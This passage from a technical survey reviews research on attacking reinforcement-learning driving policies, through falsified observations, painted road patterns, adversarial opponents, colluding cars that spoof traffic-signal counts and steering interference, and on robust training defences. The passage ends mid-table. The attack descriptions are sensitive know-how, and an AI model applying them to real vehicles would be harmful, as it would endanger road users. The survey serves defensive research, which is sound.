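Two or three well-chosen false observations did nearly as much harm as an attack on every step. The attacker's choice of which action to induce also mattered, because trying to induce a random acceleration at every step caused collisions in only 46% to 76% of runs. Falsifying observations was almost as effective as overwriting the acceleration directly, which made the PPO agent crash in every run, after 1.6 attacked steps on average.

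Fan and colleagues also claim that their attack is at least 130% more efficient than attacking continuously. That figure depends on their definition of efficiency, which is the collision rate multiplied by $e^{-0.05n}$, where $n$ is the number of attacked steps. This lowers the score by about 58% for an attack with 17 steps and by 12% for one with 2.5. The continuous attack had a higher collision rate in six of the eight comparisons at this traffic density (four agents, each with FGSM and PGD). The team did not run a detector against either attack, so their claim that using fewer steps makes an attack stealthier is untested. A sudden jump in another car's reported position might stand out more than a steady error.

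Some of the agents drove poorly even without an attack. The TD3 agent crashed in a fifth of its runs, and the PPO agent crashed in almost a third of its runs in lighter traffic. The sparse attack raised the PPO agent's rate to 78% with FGSM and 84% with PGD in the same traffic, but the increase is a fairer measure of the attack's effect than the final rate.

In the second study, *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) stated the attacker's budget and used better drivers, which crashed in at most 2% of runs without an attack. They also added a second task, merging onto a main road from a slip road. Sparse attacks are hard to learn because an attacker with only a few attempts per run, and a reward only for collisions, rarely succeeds by chance. To address this, they recorded successful attacks by earlier attackers, trained an "expert" to imitate them, and penalised the new attacker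 for departing from the expert's choices. The penalty shrank as the new attacker improved, so that the attacker could eventually surpass the expert.

With ε = 0.05 and at most four attacked steps, the guided attacker caused collisions in 56% to 83% of runs, depending on the task and the agent, and used about three steps. Its average collision rate across the six task and agent combinations was 72%, compared with 64% for an attacker trained without the expert. Most of that gain came from the TD3 agent turning left, where the rate rose from 39% to 81%. The unguided attacker's results there varied widely between training runs, so the expert seems to have helped mainly by preventing failed training. When the same agent was merging, the guided attacker had a lower collision rate than the unguided one, 56% compared with 66%.

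These rates are mostly lower than in the first study, but the agents differed and *Less is More* gives no value for ε, so it is unclear from these results how much the tighter limits mattered. *Sharpening the Spear* does not convert its ε into metres or metres per second, which makes it hard to compare the attack with normal radar error. It also does not compare its attack with one at every step, so the finding that a sparse attack nearly matches a continuous one in traffic is based on a single left turn in one simulator.

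### Attackers who cannot see inside the network

Fan and colleagues call the attack in *Less is More* black-box because the attacker sees only the car's observations and actions. But FGSM and PGD need gradients, and the paper does not explain how an attacker without the network would get them. In *Sharpening the Spear*, the function that computes the false observation takes the victim's policy as an input. A designer should treat both results as white-box, at least for the step that computes the perturbation.

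An attacker with no access at all depends on how well an attack transfers from a surrogate. The robot experiments of Zhang and colleagues included such an attack, with widely varying results. It cut HalfCheetah's reward from 7,117 to 1,637, while random noise cut it only to 5,486. On Hopper it did slightly less harm than random noise. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe, because another surrogate might match the policy better.

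The learned attacker in the same experiments did the most damage on all four robots, even though it had no access to the victim's gradients. It improved by running the victim repeatedly and observing the rewards, so this attack, like the search for painted lines, requires a copy of the victim that the attacker can run at will.

The attacks described so far may also be too slow, because they compute a new perturbation for each observation. In *Sharpening the Spear*, this takes 50 rounds of gradient calculation, by which time the car may have moved on. According to Demontis and colleagues, Tekgul and colleagues argue that a practical attack cannot depend on the current state and that there are too many states to prepare a perturbation for each. Tekgul and colleagues therefore use universal perturbations, which an attacker computes in advance and applies whatever the car observes.

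The braking example shows why this can work. Its slopes are the same in every state, so the best attack is always to add 0.05 to the gap and subtract 0.05 from the closing speed, which stops the car from braking whenever the true margin is below 0.35. In a real network the slopes vary from state to state, so the attacker has to choose one change that works well on average over many recorded observations. This is faster than tailoring the change to each state, but the attack is usually weaker.

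A stolen policy would make a very good surrogate. Demontis and colleagues list only one such theft, by Chen and colleagues. The attacker first infers from the victim's actions which family of algorithms trained it, then uses imitation learning to train a copy. The copies achieved high accuracy and high fidelity.

Demontis and colleagues do not list this attack or the universal perturbations among those tested on driving. Stealing a policy from a robotaxi would probably be harder than in these experiments, because a bystander can film the car's behaviour but does not receive its sensor data, and has to wait for useful traffic situations to occur.

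## Attacks through the road scene, other vehicles and the controls

An attacker without access to a car's sensor data can still change what the sensors detect, for example by painting the road or driving nearby. Tampering with the steering or brakes can make the car deviate from its policy's commands without falsifying any observations.

### Patterns on and beside the road

A painted pattern has to keep working as the car approaches, although its size and angle in the camera image change from frame to frame. Boloor and colleagues looked for such patterns in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Two black lines with free positions and angles take four numbers to describe, and trying every combination on a coarse grid would have required 12,960 simulated drives of 20 to 40 seconds each. The team used Bayesian optimisation instead. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far,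 and uses it to predict how well each untried pattern would work and how uncertain that prediction is. It then tries the pattern with the largest expected improvement:

$$u(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ f(\delta) - y_{\max}\right)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $f(\delta)$ is how much it changes the steering, and $y_{\max}$ is the largest change found so far. A pattern with a mediocre predicted effect can still be worth trying if the prediction is very uncertain.

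After 400 random patterns, the search chose 600 more in this way. The table shows how often the car committed each violation in those 600 drives.

| Task | Entered the opposite lane | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left bend | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight road | 77.3% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Right bend | 100% | 99.2% | 95.2% |

The search tried many patterns and favoured those similar to earlier successes, so these figures mainly show that someone with a copy of the target network can easily find harmful patterns. They don't measure the odds that a given pair of lines would work on a passing car. The target was the network trained by imitation. The team tested the reinforcement-learning network only with a simpler grid search, using single lines and parallel pairs.

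Boloor and colleagues also examined why the right bend was so dangerous. The imitation network followed the yellow centre line and steered right when the road had no painted attack lines, but steered left when they were added. Its strongest internal responses then came from the painted lines and resembled its responses to the kerb in a left bend, so it had probably mistaken the paint for a kerb. The team recommended more varied training images but did not test a defence.

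Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, attacked a policy that was trained by reinforcement learning. They used CarRacing-v0, a simple racing game that shows the track from above in shades of grey. They fixed a rectangle of 25 × 30 pixels beside the track and adjusted its shades to bring the car to a chosen place within $T = 25$ steps:

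$$\min_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| o_t - o_{\text{target}} \right\|_2^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the pattern, $o_t$ is the view at step $t$, and $o_{\text{target}}$ is the view from the chosen place. Each view depends on the car's earlier actions, which depend on how the pattern looked at the time. To calculate gradients through this chain, the team trained a second network to predict the next view from the current view and action. They also needed access to the victim's network, so the attack is white-box.

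The paper reports that the pattern cut the reward collected over the 25 steps by 18% on a straight and by 32% in both left and right bends. A random pattern cut the reward by 11% in the right bend and had no effect on the straight or in the left bend. On the straight, the target was a position completely off the road, but the car ended up only partly off it. The paper doesn't report how often the car left its lane.

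The successful pattern was conspicuous, with an ε of 0.9 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. At an ε of 0.1, it changed the car's actions no more than a random pattern did. Being conspicuous is less of a problem for a poster than for a falsified camera feed, because people expect posters to stand out. The attack also weakened when the team moved the rectangle far enough from the track to be partly out of view. Buddareddygari and colleagues did not test a defence either. Demontis and colleagues list another painted-road attack on a reinforcement-learning agent, in which Xiao and colleagues made the car drive suboptimally.

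### Opponents that mislead by how they move

Other road users also influence what a car observes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, showed that an opponent can exploit this simply by moving in ways that the victim handles badly. They modelled the situation as a game in which the next state depends on the actions of both players. As with false observations, a victim with a fixed policy $\pi_v$ becomes part of the attacker's environment:

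$$P_{\text{att}}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, a_v)$$

Gleave and colleagues' attacker needed no access to the inside of the victim's network.

The experiments used simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. Earlier researchers had trained the runner by self-play for at least 680 million steps, and Gleave and colleagues trained a hostile blocker against it for 20 million. The hostile blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

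The team hid the blocker's position from the runner to find out whether the runner had been confused or outplayed. The "blind" runner won 99% of games against the hostile blocker, though it did worse than before against the ordinary one. The hostile blocker must therefore have been winning by influencing what the runner observed. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner.

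Retraining the runner against the hostile blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%, but a runner retrained only in this way lost its ability to beat the ordinary blocker. When Gleave and colleagues mixed both opponents in training, the ordinary blocker's win rate rose only from 48% to 57%. They then trained a new hostile blocker against each retrained runner, and each new blocker won at least as often as the first had against the original runner. The new blockers tripped the runner up instead of confusing it, which Gleave and colleagues take as a sign that retraining had removed some of the weakness. Testing the retrained runners against only the old hostile blocker would have missed the attacks that still worked.

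Such an attack does not require physical contact. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a robot trained with PPO had to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated person moved about on the other side of a road that neither could cross. The person learned to loiter near a corner, and in one episode the robot froze on its way to the second box and did not move again. A pedestrian who found a similar weakness in a robotaxi could stop it while standing on the pavement.

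### Hostile cars or hard traffic

Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to a simulated motorway. They used PPO to train an ego vehicle among cars that followed fixed rules for keeping their distance and changing lanes. They then used TD3 to train hostile cars against it, and trained a new ego vehicle among those hostile cars. Unlike the cars whose movements trigger a backdoor, these hostile cars did not interfere with the victim's training.

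The hostile car's reward depended only on collisions:

| Outcome | Reward for the hostile car |
|---|---|
| Only the ego vehicle crashes | 1 |
| Both crash | 0.5 |
| Only the hostile car crashes | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

This is a general-sum game, because the ego vehicle is also rewarded for speed and for keeping to the right-hand lane. The original ego vehicle earned less reward among the hostile cars than among the rule-following ones. Over 100 test runs, the new ego vehicle earned more reward than the original and lasted longer before crashing. The paper shows these results in charts and gives no collision rates. No new attackers were trained against the new ego vehicle, which is the test that Gleave and colleagues' defence failed.

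Much of this may not count as an attack on the policy. A hostile car gets half a point for a crash that involves both vehicles, so it can score by ramming the ego vehicle, which even a perfect driver cannot always avoid. Gleave and colleagues restricted their study to zero-sum games for a related reason, noting that even the best policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity such as driving. A car that gives way to avoid a crash will lose time to anyone who keeps cutting in, but it would be wrong to train it not to give way.

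A crash can reasonably be blamed on a weakness in the policy if a competent driver in the same car, with the same information, could have avoided it, whether the other driver was malicious or careless. If a competent driver could not have avoided it, retraining the policy won't help much. Replaying the hostile cars' movements against several different policies could help show which crashes are the policy's fault, since a crash that occurs with only one policy is probably due to that policy. Srinivasan and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They present their hostile cars mainly as a way to create situations that rule-following traffic never produces, and for that purpose it matters less whether the cars are attackers or merely difficult.

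### Cooperative driving and traffic signals

Cars that coordinate with one another give an attacker more opportunities. According to a survey by Demontis and colleagues, Alzubaidi and colleagues proposed two attacks on cooperative driving in 2025, both carried out by a hostile participant in the traffic. One steers the group towards unsafe states to cause as many collisions as possible, and the other lowers the vehicles' average speed. The survey does not report how often they succeeded. The speed attack could be harder to notice. A convoy member that repeatedly braked a little would delay every car behind it without causing an accident, so a monitor that counted only collisions would miss it.

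Defences for cooperating cars include training and message checking. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Aouf, 2025) uses training. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Networks* (Parada and Angeloudis) proposes checking messages with a system that models the other agents' thinking and measures how far each can be trusted.

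Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, studied how cars can attack traffic signals that learn when to turn green from messages in which nearby cars announce their presence. A car that holds several digital certificates can pose as several cars, which makes the road it is on look busier to the signal.

The team simulated 493 cars on Monaco's road network, which has 30 junctions with signals. Thirty of the cars colluded, and each could report itself as anything from zero to ten vehicles. They did not know the signals' policy. They used PPO to learn how many vehicles to report, sharing information with other colluding cars at the same junction. The table gives average times per car in seconds.

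| What the colluding cars report | Colluders' waiting time | Colluders' travel time | Others' waiting time | Others' travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 15.3 | 83.3 | 25.3 | 121.8 |
| Always ten vehicles | 2.0 | 69.8 | 37.6 | 134.6 |
| A learned number | 1.2 | 69.1 | 40.9 | 138.1 |

The learned strategy almost eliminated the colluders' waiting time and lengthened everyone else's journeys by 13%. But always reporting ten vehicles worked nearly as well, and the learned strategy saved only 0.8 seconds more per trip. The main weakness is therefore that the signals rely on an unverified vehicle count. A conventional signal that used the same messages would probably be vulnerable too, although Qu and colleagues tested only one type of learned signal. They also found that each colluding car saved less time as more cars joined the group.

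Qu and colleagues suggest three defences but test none of them. The first is to retrain the signals often, since the colluders would need at least a year of real traffic to complete 1,000 training runs. This might defeat the learned strategy, but always reporting ten vehicles requires no training. The second is stricter control of certificates, which would address the cause but reduce drivers' privacy somewhat. The third is to detect abnormal reports. The problem may grow if signals come to rely on cooperative perception, in which cars also share what their sensors detect, because a car could then send false reports about other vehicles as well as itself. Li, Zhu and Feng (2025) have begun to study such systems in *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*.

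### Interference with steering and brakes

An attack on the actuators takes effect after the policy has chosen its action, so it bypasses any defence that checks or cleans the observation. In *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues tested such an attack on a simulated motorway in CARLA. The victim drove at 16 metres per second and had 18 seconds to pass six slower cars. The attacker tried to cause a side collision by adding a limited error to the steering, and had no control over the throttle or brakes.

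The attacker relied on its own camera on the car's roof or on a hidden motion sensor, without seeing the victim's sensor data. It learned when to attack through reinforcement learning on an identical driving agent. The camera version was more successful, but the motion sensor would be harder to discover.

The steering command in these experiments is a weighted average of a new request and the previous command. If $u_t$ is the policy's request and $\delta_t$ is the attacker's error, the command is

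$$a_t = (1-\alpha)(u_t + \delta_t) + \alpha\, a_{t-1}$$

Part of each error therefore carries over to the next step. If $\alpha$ is set to 0.8 for illustration, a constant error shifts the command by 20% of its size after one step and 67% after five, unless the policy counteracts it. The attacker has to sustain the error for several steps, during which the car can detect the drift and steer back.

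Wu and colleagues compared two victims that had completed the task without collisions. One was an end-to-end agent trained with SAC, which drove from images. The other was CARLA's conventional autopilot, which plans a path and follows it with a feedback controller. The autopilot kept closer to its path under attack. They credit the feedback controller, which corrects deviations promptly, and suggest that the learned agent sacrificed some steering accuracy for the other goals in its reward. But the two victims also differ in their inputs and planning, so the comparison cannot show that reinforcement learning itself caused the gap. A learned policy with the same feedback controller might do just as well as the autopilot.

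An attacker who wants to interfere as little as possible has to choose when to interfere. In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee and colleagues (2019) plan the attack over a window of $H$ steps with a total budget $B$. The attacker simulates the next $H$ steps on copies of the agent and its environment, and uses gradients to find the most harmful change at each step. The attacker scales the changes back if they exceed the budget, then repeats the process from the next state.

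Suppose the most harmful changes over four steps have sizes 0.1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and their total cannot exceed 1. The closest sequence within this budget is 0, 0.65, 0.35 and 0, so the attacker acts only at the two steps that matter most. The method depends on a simulation that starts from exactly the same state as the real system, which would be hard to arrange in traffic.

In left-turn experiments, Fan and colleagues found that overwriting the acceleration was slightly more effective than falsifying observations, but they warn that it may be easier to detect.

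An attacker can also change how the car responds to a command without altering the command itself, for example by making the road slippery. This changes the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of the decision problem. A policy that has learned how far the car travels while braking will then brake too late, even though its observation is correct and the brakes respond as commanded. Demontis and colleagues list Xiao and colleagues' work under all three routes: false observations, altered actions and a changed environment.

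### Why resistance to false observations is not enough

An attacker who falsifies an observation can only make the policy choose an action that it would take for some observation within the attack budget. If the policy chooses the same action for all those observations, the attack fails. This does not protect against an attacker who replaces the action after the policy has chosen it, and can even make matters worse.

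Suppose that at every step a car moves towards the centre of its lane by $k$ times its apparent distance from the centre. An attacker who falsifies that distance by 0.2 metres for one step shifts the car by $0.2k$ metres. If the attacker instead pushes the car sideways by 0.1 metres at every step, the car drifts until the correction balances the push, at $0.1/k$ metres from the centre.

| Strength of correction, $k$ | Shift after one false observation | Lasting shift from the push |
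|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 m | 0.2 m |
| 0.1 | 0.02 m | 1.0 m |

Making the car less sensitive to its observations reduces the first kind of damage to a fifth but makes the second kind five times as large. Real policies are more complicated, but a designer who has trained a policy to ignore small changes in its observations should test separately whether it still corrects small deviations on the road.

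Action-robust training prepares a policy for disturbed actions by including an artificial attacker in training. In its general form, the agent looks for the policy that does best against the worst disturbance of at most size $b$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{|\delta_t| \le b}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,\ a_t + \delta_t)\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

The disturbed action also determines the next state, so the agent has an incentive to avoid situations where a small error would be disastrous. It might brake earlier or leave more room when overtaking. According to the survey by Demontis and colleagues, Tessler and colleagues treat this as a game between agent and attacker, while Tan and colleagues use adversarial training against disturbed actions and actuators. The game approach has a firmer theoretical basis but needs more computation. The survey also lists a method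 by Bukharin and colleagues for systems with several agents, which covers disturbances to either observations or actions.

The survey's table lists both Tessler's and Tan's methods as defences against training-time attacks, probably because the artificial attacker is active during training. But the resulting policy is meant to withstand disturbances after deployment, so a designer looking for defences for that stage could easily overlook both methods. Gleave and colleagues cite similar training methods for changed dynamics, in which the artificial attacker pushes the agent or varies properties such as friction.

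Wu and colleagues tested retraining on their motorway. Fine-tuning the SAC agent on attacked drives improved its driving under attack but worsened its normal driving. Changing the mix of attacked and normal drives reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. They also tried a progressive neural network, which keeps the original network for normal driving and adds a second one for driving under attack. It outperformed fine-tuning under attack and preserved the agent's normal driving skills. However, the designer has to know the attacker's strategy in advance.

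## Training a policy to withstand false observations

Wu and colleagues' progressive network could resist only an attacker whose strategy the designer knew in advance. Adversarial training is meant to remove this requirement by training an artificial attacker alongside the agent, so that the agent keeps facing new attacks. Another approach penalises the agent during training whenever a small change in its observation would change its action. The recent driving methods combine adversarial training with this penalty.

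### Training as a game

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats training as a zero-sum game between the agent and an adversary whose reward is the agent's with the sign reversed. As in action-robust training, the agent tries to do as well as possible against the worst disturbance. The adversary is a second policy that learns to cause that disturbance.

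The team alternated between training the agent against a fixed adversary and training the adversary against the fixed agent. An adversary that never changed would have been easier to train against, but the agent might have learned to beat only that one.

The agents were simulated robots, and the adversary pushed them, for instance at the feet. A push changes the robot's true state but leaves its observations accurate, so the experiments do not cover false observations. Later defences against false observations use the same game, however. Without any disturbance, the best robot trained in the game scored 7 to 8% higher than the best ordinary one on two of the five tasks and about the same on the other three. When Pinto and colleagues froze the agents and trained new adversaries against them, the agents trained in the game still did better than ordinary ones.

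The game is difficult to balance. Pinto and colleagues warned that an adversary with too much force makes learning unstable and can stop the agent from completing its task. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) adds that the adversary can learn faster than the agent, with a similar effect. Even when neither side dominates, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that the best solution is usually hard to find because the optimisation problem is not convex for either player. One remedy is to train the agent against a mixture of the adversary's current behaviour and the average of its past behaviour. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) reports that this reduces overfitting to the adversary's latest disturbances.

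The obvious way to extend the idea to false observations is to attack the agent's observations during training with a standard gradient method. Zhang and colleagues tried this on three simulated robots in 2020 and got poor results. The table gives the average reward without an attack and the reward under the most damaging of five attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Half of training steps attacked | PPO with a penalty |
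|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

The robots that were attacked during training barely learned to move. The last column shows the proposed method, which adds a penalty to the training objective.

### Penalising changes of action

The penalty is easiest to see in a policy that chooses an acceleration. Let $\mu(s)$ be the average acceleration that the policy chooses when it observes $s$, and $\sigma$ the random spread around it. For each state visited in training, the method searches the permitted false observations $B(s)$ for the one that moves the average furthest, and charges the agent for the difference:

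$$\text{penalty} = \sum_s\ \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \frac{\left(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This term is called a regulariser. At the true observation, the difference is zero and the gradient gives the search no direction, so one version starts with random noise. Another computes an upper limit on the difference and penalises that instead.

For a DQN, which picks the action with the highest value, the penalty depends on how far a false observation can raise another action's value relative to that of the preferred action. In the earlier braking example, where the margin was $0.5 - 4d + 3v$, the attacker could change the margin from 0.25 in favour of braking to 0.10 against it, and training would now penalise the agent for that change.

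Suppose training halves both slopes, which gives a margin of $0.5 - 2d + 1.5v$. In the same situation the margin is now 0.375 and the attacker can subtract only 0.175, so the car brakes despite the attack. But robustness can also make a car more cautious. At a closing speed of 9 metres per second, this one now starts braking at a gap of 59 metres instead of 46, even when no one is attacking.

Zhang and colleagues justified the penalty with a theorem. Let $V$ be the value of a state without an attack and $\tilde V$ its value under the strongest attacker. The largest loss in any state satisfies

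$$\max_s \left[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\right] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] r_{\max}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of any reward. $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of actions. It is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they never choose the same action.

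With a discount factor of 0.99, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 9,900 and $\alpha$ is 19,802 times $r_{\max}$. Every return lies between $-100\,r_{\max}$ and $100\,r_{\max}$, so no attack can cause a loss greater than $200\,r_{\max}$. Suppose a car brakes with a probability of 95% when its observation is true and 90% when it is false. The distance is 0.05, and the theorem limits the loss to $990\,r_{\max}$, which is weaker than the limit of $200\,r_{\max}$ that holds without it. The theorem gives a tighter limit only when the distance is below about 0.01 in every state. For a policy that chooses accelerations with a spread of 1 metre per second squared, this means the attacker must not be able to shift the average by more than about 0.025 metres per second squared.

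The bound is so loose partly because it assumes that every altered action can change all later states, and it sums these effects over the whole future. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound becomes informative at a distance of about 0.11, but most driving agents need to plan further ahead than that discount factor allows. For a DQN, the distance is always 0 or 1, so the bound is useless if the attacker can change the action in even one state.

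Training does not enforce the bound in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, because the theorem concerns the worst of all states, while the penalty is summed over only the states the agent visited. The theorem is a reason to think that steadier actions help, but the evidence that they do comes from the experiments. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives new bounds of this kind from an earlier theorem.

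The experimental results are encouraging but uneven. The Humanoid agent kept 92% of its reward under attack, while the Hopper agent lost more than half. *Robust Q-Learning against State Perturbations* argues that penalties of this kind do not protect an agent well enough against strong attacks.

An alternative is distillation, in which a second network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained one. There is no reason to expect that copying a policy will by itself make it robust, and Carlini and Wagner designed their attack on classifiers partly to defeat a defence of this kind. Fischer and colleagues instead trained the copy to give the same answer for all observations within the budget. In results that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, this copy scored 191 under attack in the Atari game BankHeist, compared with 56 for an ordinary DQN. Without an attack, however, it scored only 239, compared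 with 1,308 for the ordinary DQN. A DQN trained with the penalty scored 1,006 under a stronger attack and 1,245 without one. The distilled agent did better than the penalty-trained DQN in one of the four games, Freeway, although it again faced the weaker attack.

Distillation might still suit developers who already train a camera network to copy a teacher, as Xiaomi does, because they could add robust training at that stage. None of the driving experiments below tests this.

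### Alternating with a learned attacker

The penalty treats each state separately, whereas a learned attacker plans ahead. Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore returned to alternating training, using the attacker that had made simulated robots run backwards. The agent trains on that attacker's false observations, and then the attacker trains again.

The attacker observes the true state, but the agent now receives only the false observation, so it cannot be sure what the true state is. Remembering earlier observations may help. If the gap to the car in front was 40 metres and closing a moment ago, a reading of 45 metres is suspicious, but a policy that uses only the latest observation cannot detect the inconsistency.

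There may also be no single best policy to train. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved that under the strongest attacker, there is sometimes no policy that does at least as well as every other in all states, because protecting one state lowers the value of another. A developer therefore has to decide which situations matter most. They also gave a three-state example in which an attacker reduces the normally optimal policy's reward to zero but does not affect a policy that acts at random.

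Training two learners also doubles the computation and experience required, according to Liang, Sun and colleagues in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*. They propose a method that does not use a learned attacker.

### Attackers that look for collisions

Much of the work on driving concerns the choice of the attacker's goal and limits on how far the driving policy may change in response to an attack. In *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, He, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated car that could keep its lane or move left or right. Their attacker scaled and shifted the car's observations to change its action probabilities as much as possible. It chose the scaling and shift by Bayesian optimisation, the method used in the search for painted lines, which needs no gradients. The car learned to maximise its return while keeping the average change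 in its action probabilities within a limit.

That attacker made no distinction between a harmless lane change and a dangerous one. The successor in He, Huang and Lv (2024), in *Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations*, known as DARRL, looks for false observations that lead to safety violations such as collisions. The driver has to keep two quantities within bounds while under attack: the change in its policy and the expected cost of violations. In outline, it solves

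$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s))\big] \le \kappa_1, \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(\hat s, \hat a)\big] \le \kappa_2$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two policies, $C$ is the cost, and $\hat a$ is the action chosen from the false observation. This is a constrained Markov decision process. The usual way to solve one is to attach a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint. The price rises while the driver breaks the constraint and falls once the driver satisfies it, so the developer does not have to guess the right penalty in advance.

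He and colleagues tested the method on a motorway, a slip road and a junction, and report that the car drove reliably under the worst attacks they could find. Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, object that such methods prepare the car for a relatively small set of worst cases. They trained a generative model to produce many different sequences of sensor errors that end in a collision, and a planner to avoid the resulting paths. At a simulated junction, the planner crashed and ran late less often than a standard rule-based driver. They did not compare it with DARRL, so it is unclear whether covering more failures protects the car better than training on the worst ones.

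### An attacker that plans ahead

DARRL's attacker looks for the best false observation at one moment. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) replaced it with an attacker that plans over the whole run. Their method, IGCARL, uses the same left turn across traffic as the group's sparse attacks. As in those attacks, the attacker is rewarded only for collisions and chooses which acceleration to induce, but it can attack at every step.

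The driver's reward for speed and penalty for collisions are the same as in those attacks, but it also has to satisfy two constraints:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\text{adv}}(s, \pi(s))\big] \le 0.01, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \pi(s) - \pi(\hat s)\rVert^2\big] \le 0.01$$

$Q^{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's action value. Because the attacker is rewarded only for collisions, this is roughly its estimate of the probability of a crash if the car takes that action and the attack continues. When the car's observations are accurate, the first constraint therefore discourages it from entering a situation the attacker could exploit. The second keeps the car's acceleration under attack close to what it would be without the attack. Fan and colleagues illustrate each constraint with a single left turn but do not report success rates with either constraint removed.

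The table gives the percentage of runs in which the car completed the turn without a collision. Almost all the other runs in these columns ended in a crash.

| Budget ε | Ordinary SAC | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| 0.01 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 96.0 |
| 0.03 | 35.4 | 57.3 | 74.5 |
| 0.05 | 6.5 | 68.2 | 87.2 |

Fan and colleagues claim that IGCARL improves the success rate by at least 27.9% over earlier methods. This is a relative gain; at ε = 0.05, the success rate rose from 68.2% to 87.2%, or 19 percentage points, and the collision rate fell from 31.8% to 12.8%. The claim holds only for the two larger values of ε, because at ε = 0.01 IGCARL did slightly worse than both DARRL and ordinary SAC.

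IGCARL did better at 0.05 than at 0.03, which is odd. An attacker with the larger budget can use every false observation available with the smaller one, so a perfect attacker would do at least as much damage. The team may have trained a separate driver for each budget. If the same driver faced both, the attacker at 0.05 failed to find some effective attacks, and the driver's true success rate at that budget is no higher than 74.5%.

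The team also tried attacks that IGCARL had not trained on. Random noise with ε = 0.05 never changed its action by more than 0.15, but sometimes changed DARRL's by more than 0.2. A simple gradient attack, tried on five observations, changed IGCARL's action by no more than 0.1. These tests measured actions, not collisions, and a policy that is steady on the tested observations can still fail on others. For example, TD3 was the steadiest of the older methods under the gradient attack, but the agent trained with it succeeded in only 5.3% of runs against the planning attacker at ε = 0.05.

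In lighter and denser traffic, IGCARL still outperformed DARRL by about 10% at ε = 0.05. The paper does not specify whether this difference is relative or in percentage points.

### An attacker with five attempts

The group's earlier attacks had shown that two or three false observations could be enough for a crash. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, therefore trained a driver against an attacker that may strike at no more than five of a run's 30 steps. Their method, criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning (CARRL), again rewards the attacker only for causing safety-critical failures such as collisions. If $x_t$ is 1 when the attacker strikes and 0 otherwise, the attacker and the driver have one constraint each:

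$$\sum_t x_t \le 5, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s_t)\big) \mid x_t = 1\big] \le 0.1$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is another measure of how much two sets of action probabilities differ. The constraint covers only attacked steps, because the difference is zero at all other steps and including them would lower the average.

Attacked steps make up at most a sixth of a full run, which leaves the policy few examples to learn from. CARRL therefore stores these steps in a separate memory and draws half of every training batch from it. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision. SAC-Lag trains under a safety constraint but without an attacker.

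| Budget ε | PPO | SAC-Lag | DARRL | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0 | 3.7 | 18.3 | 0.0 |
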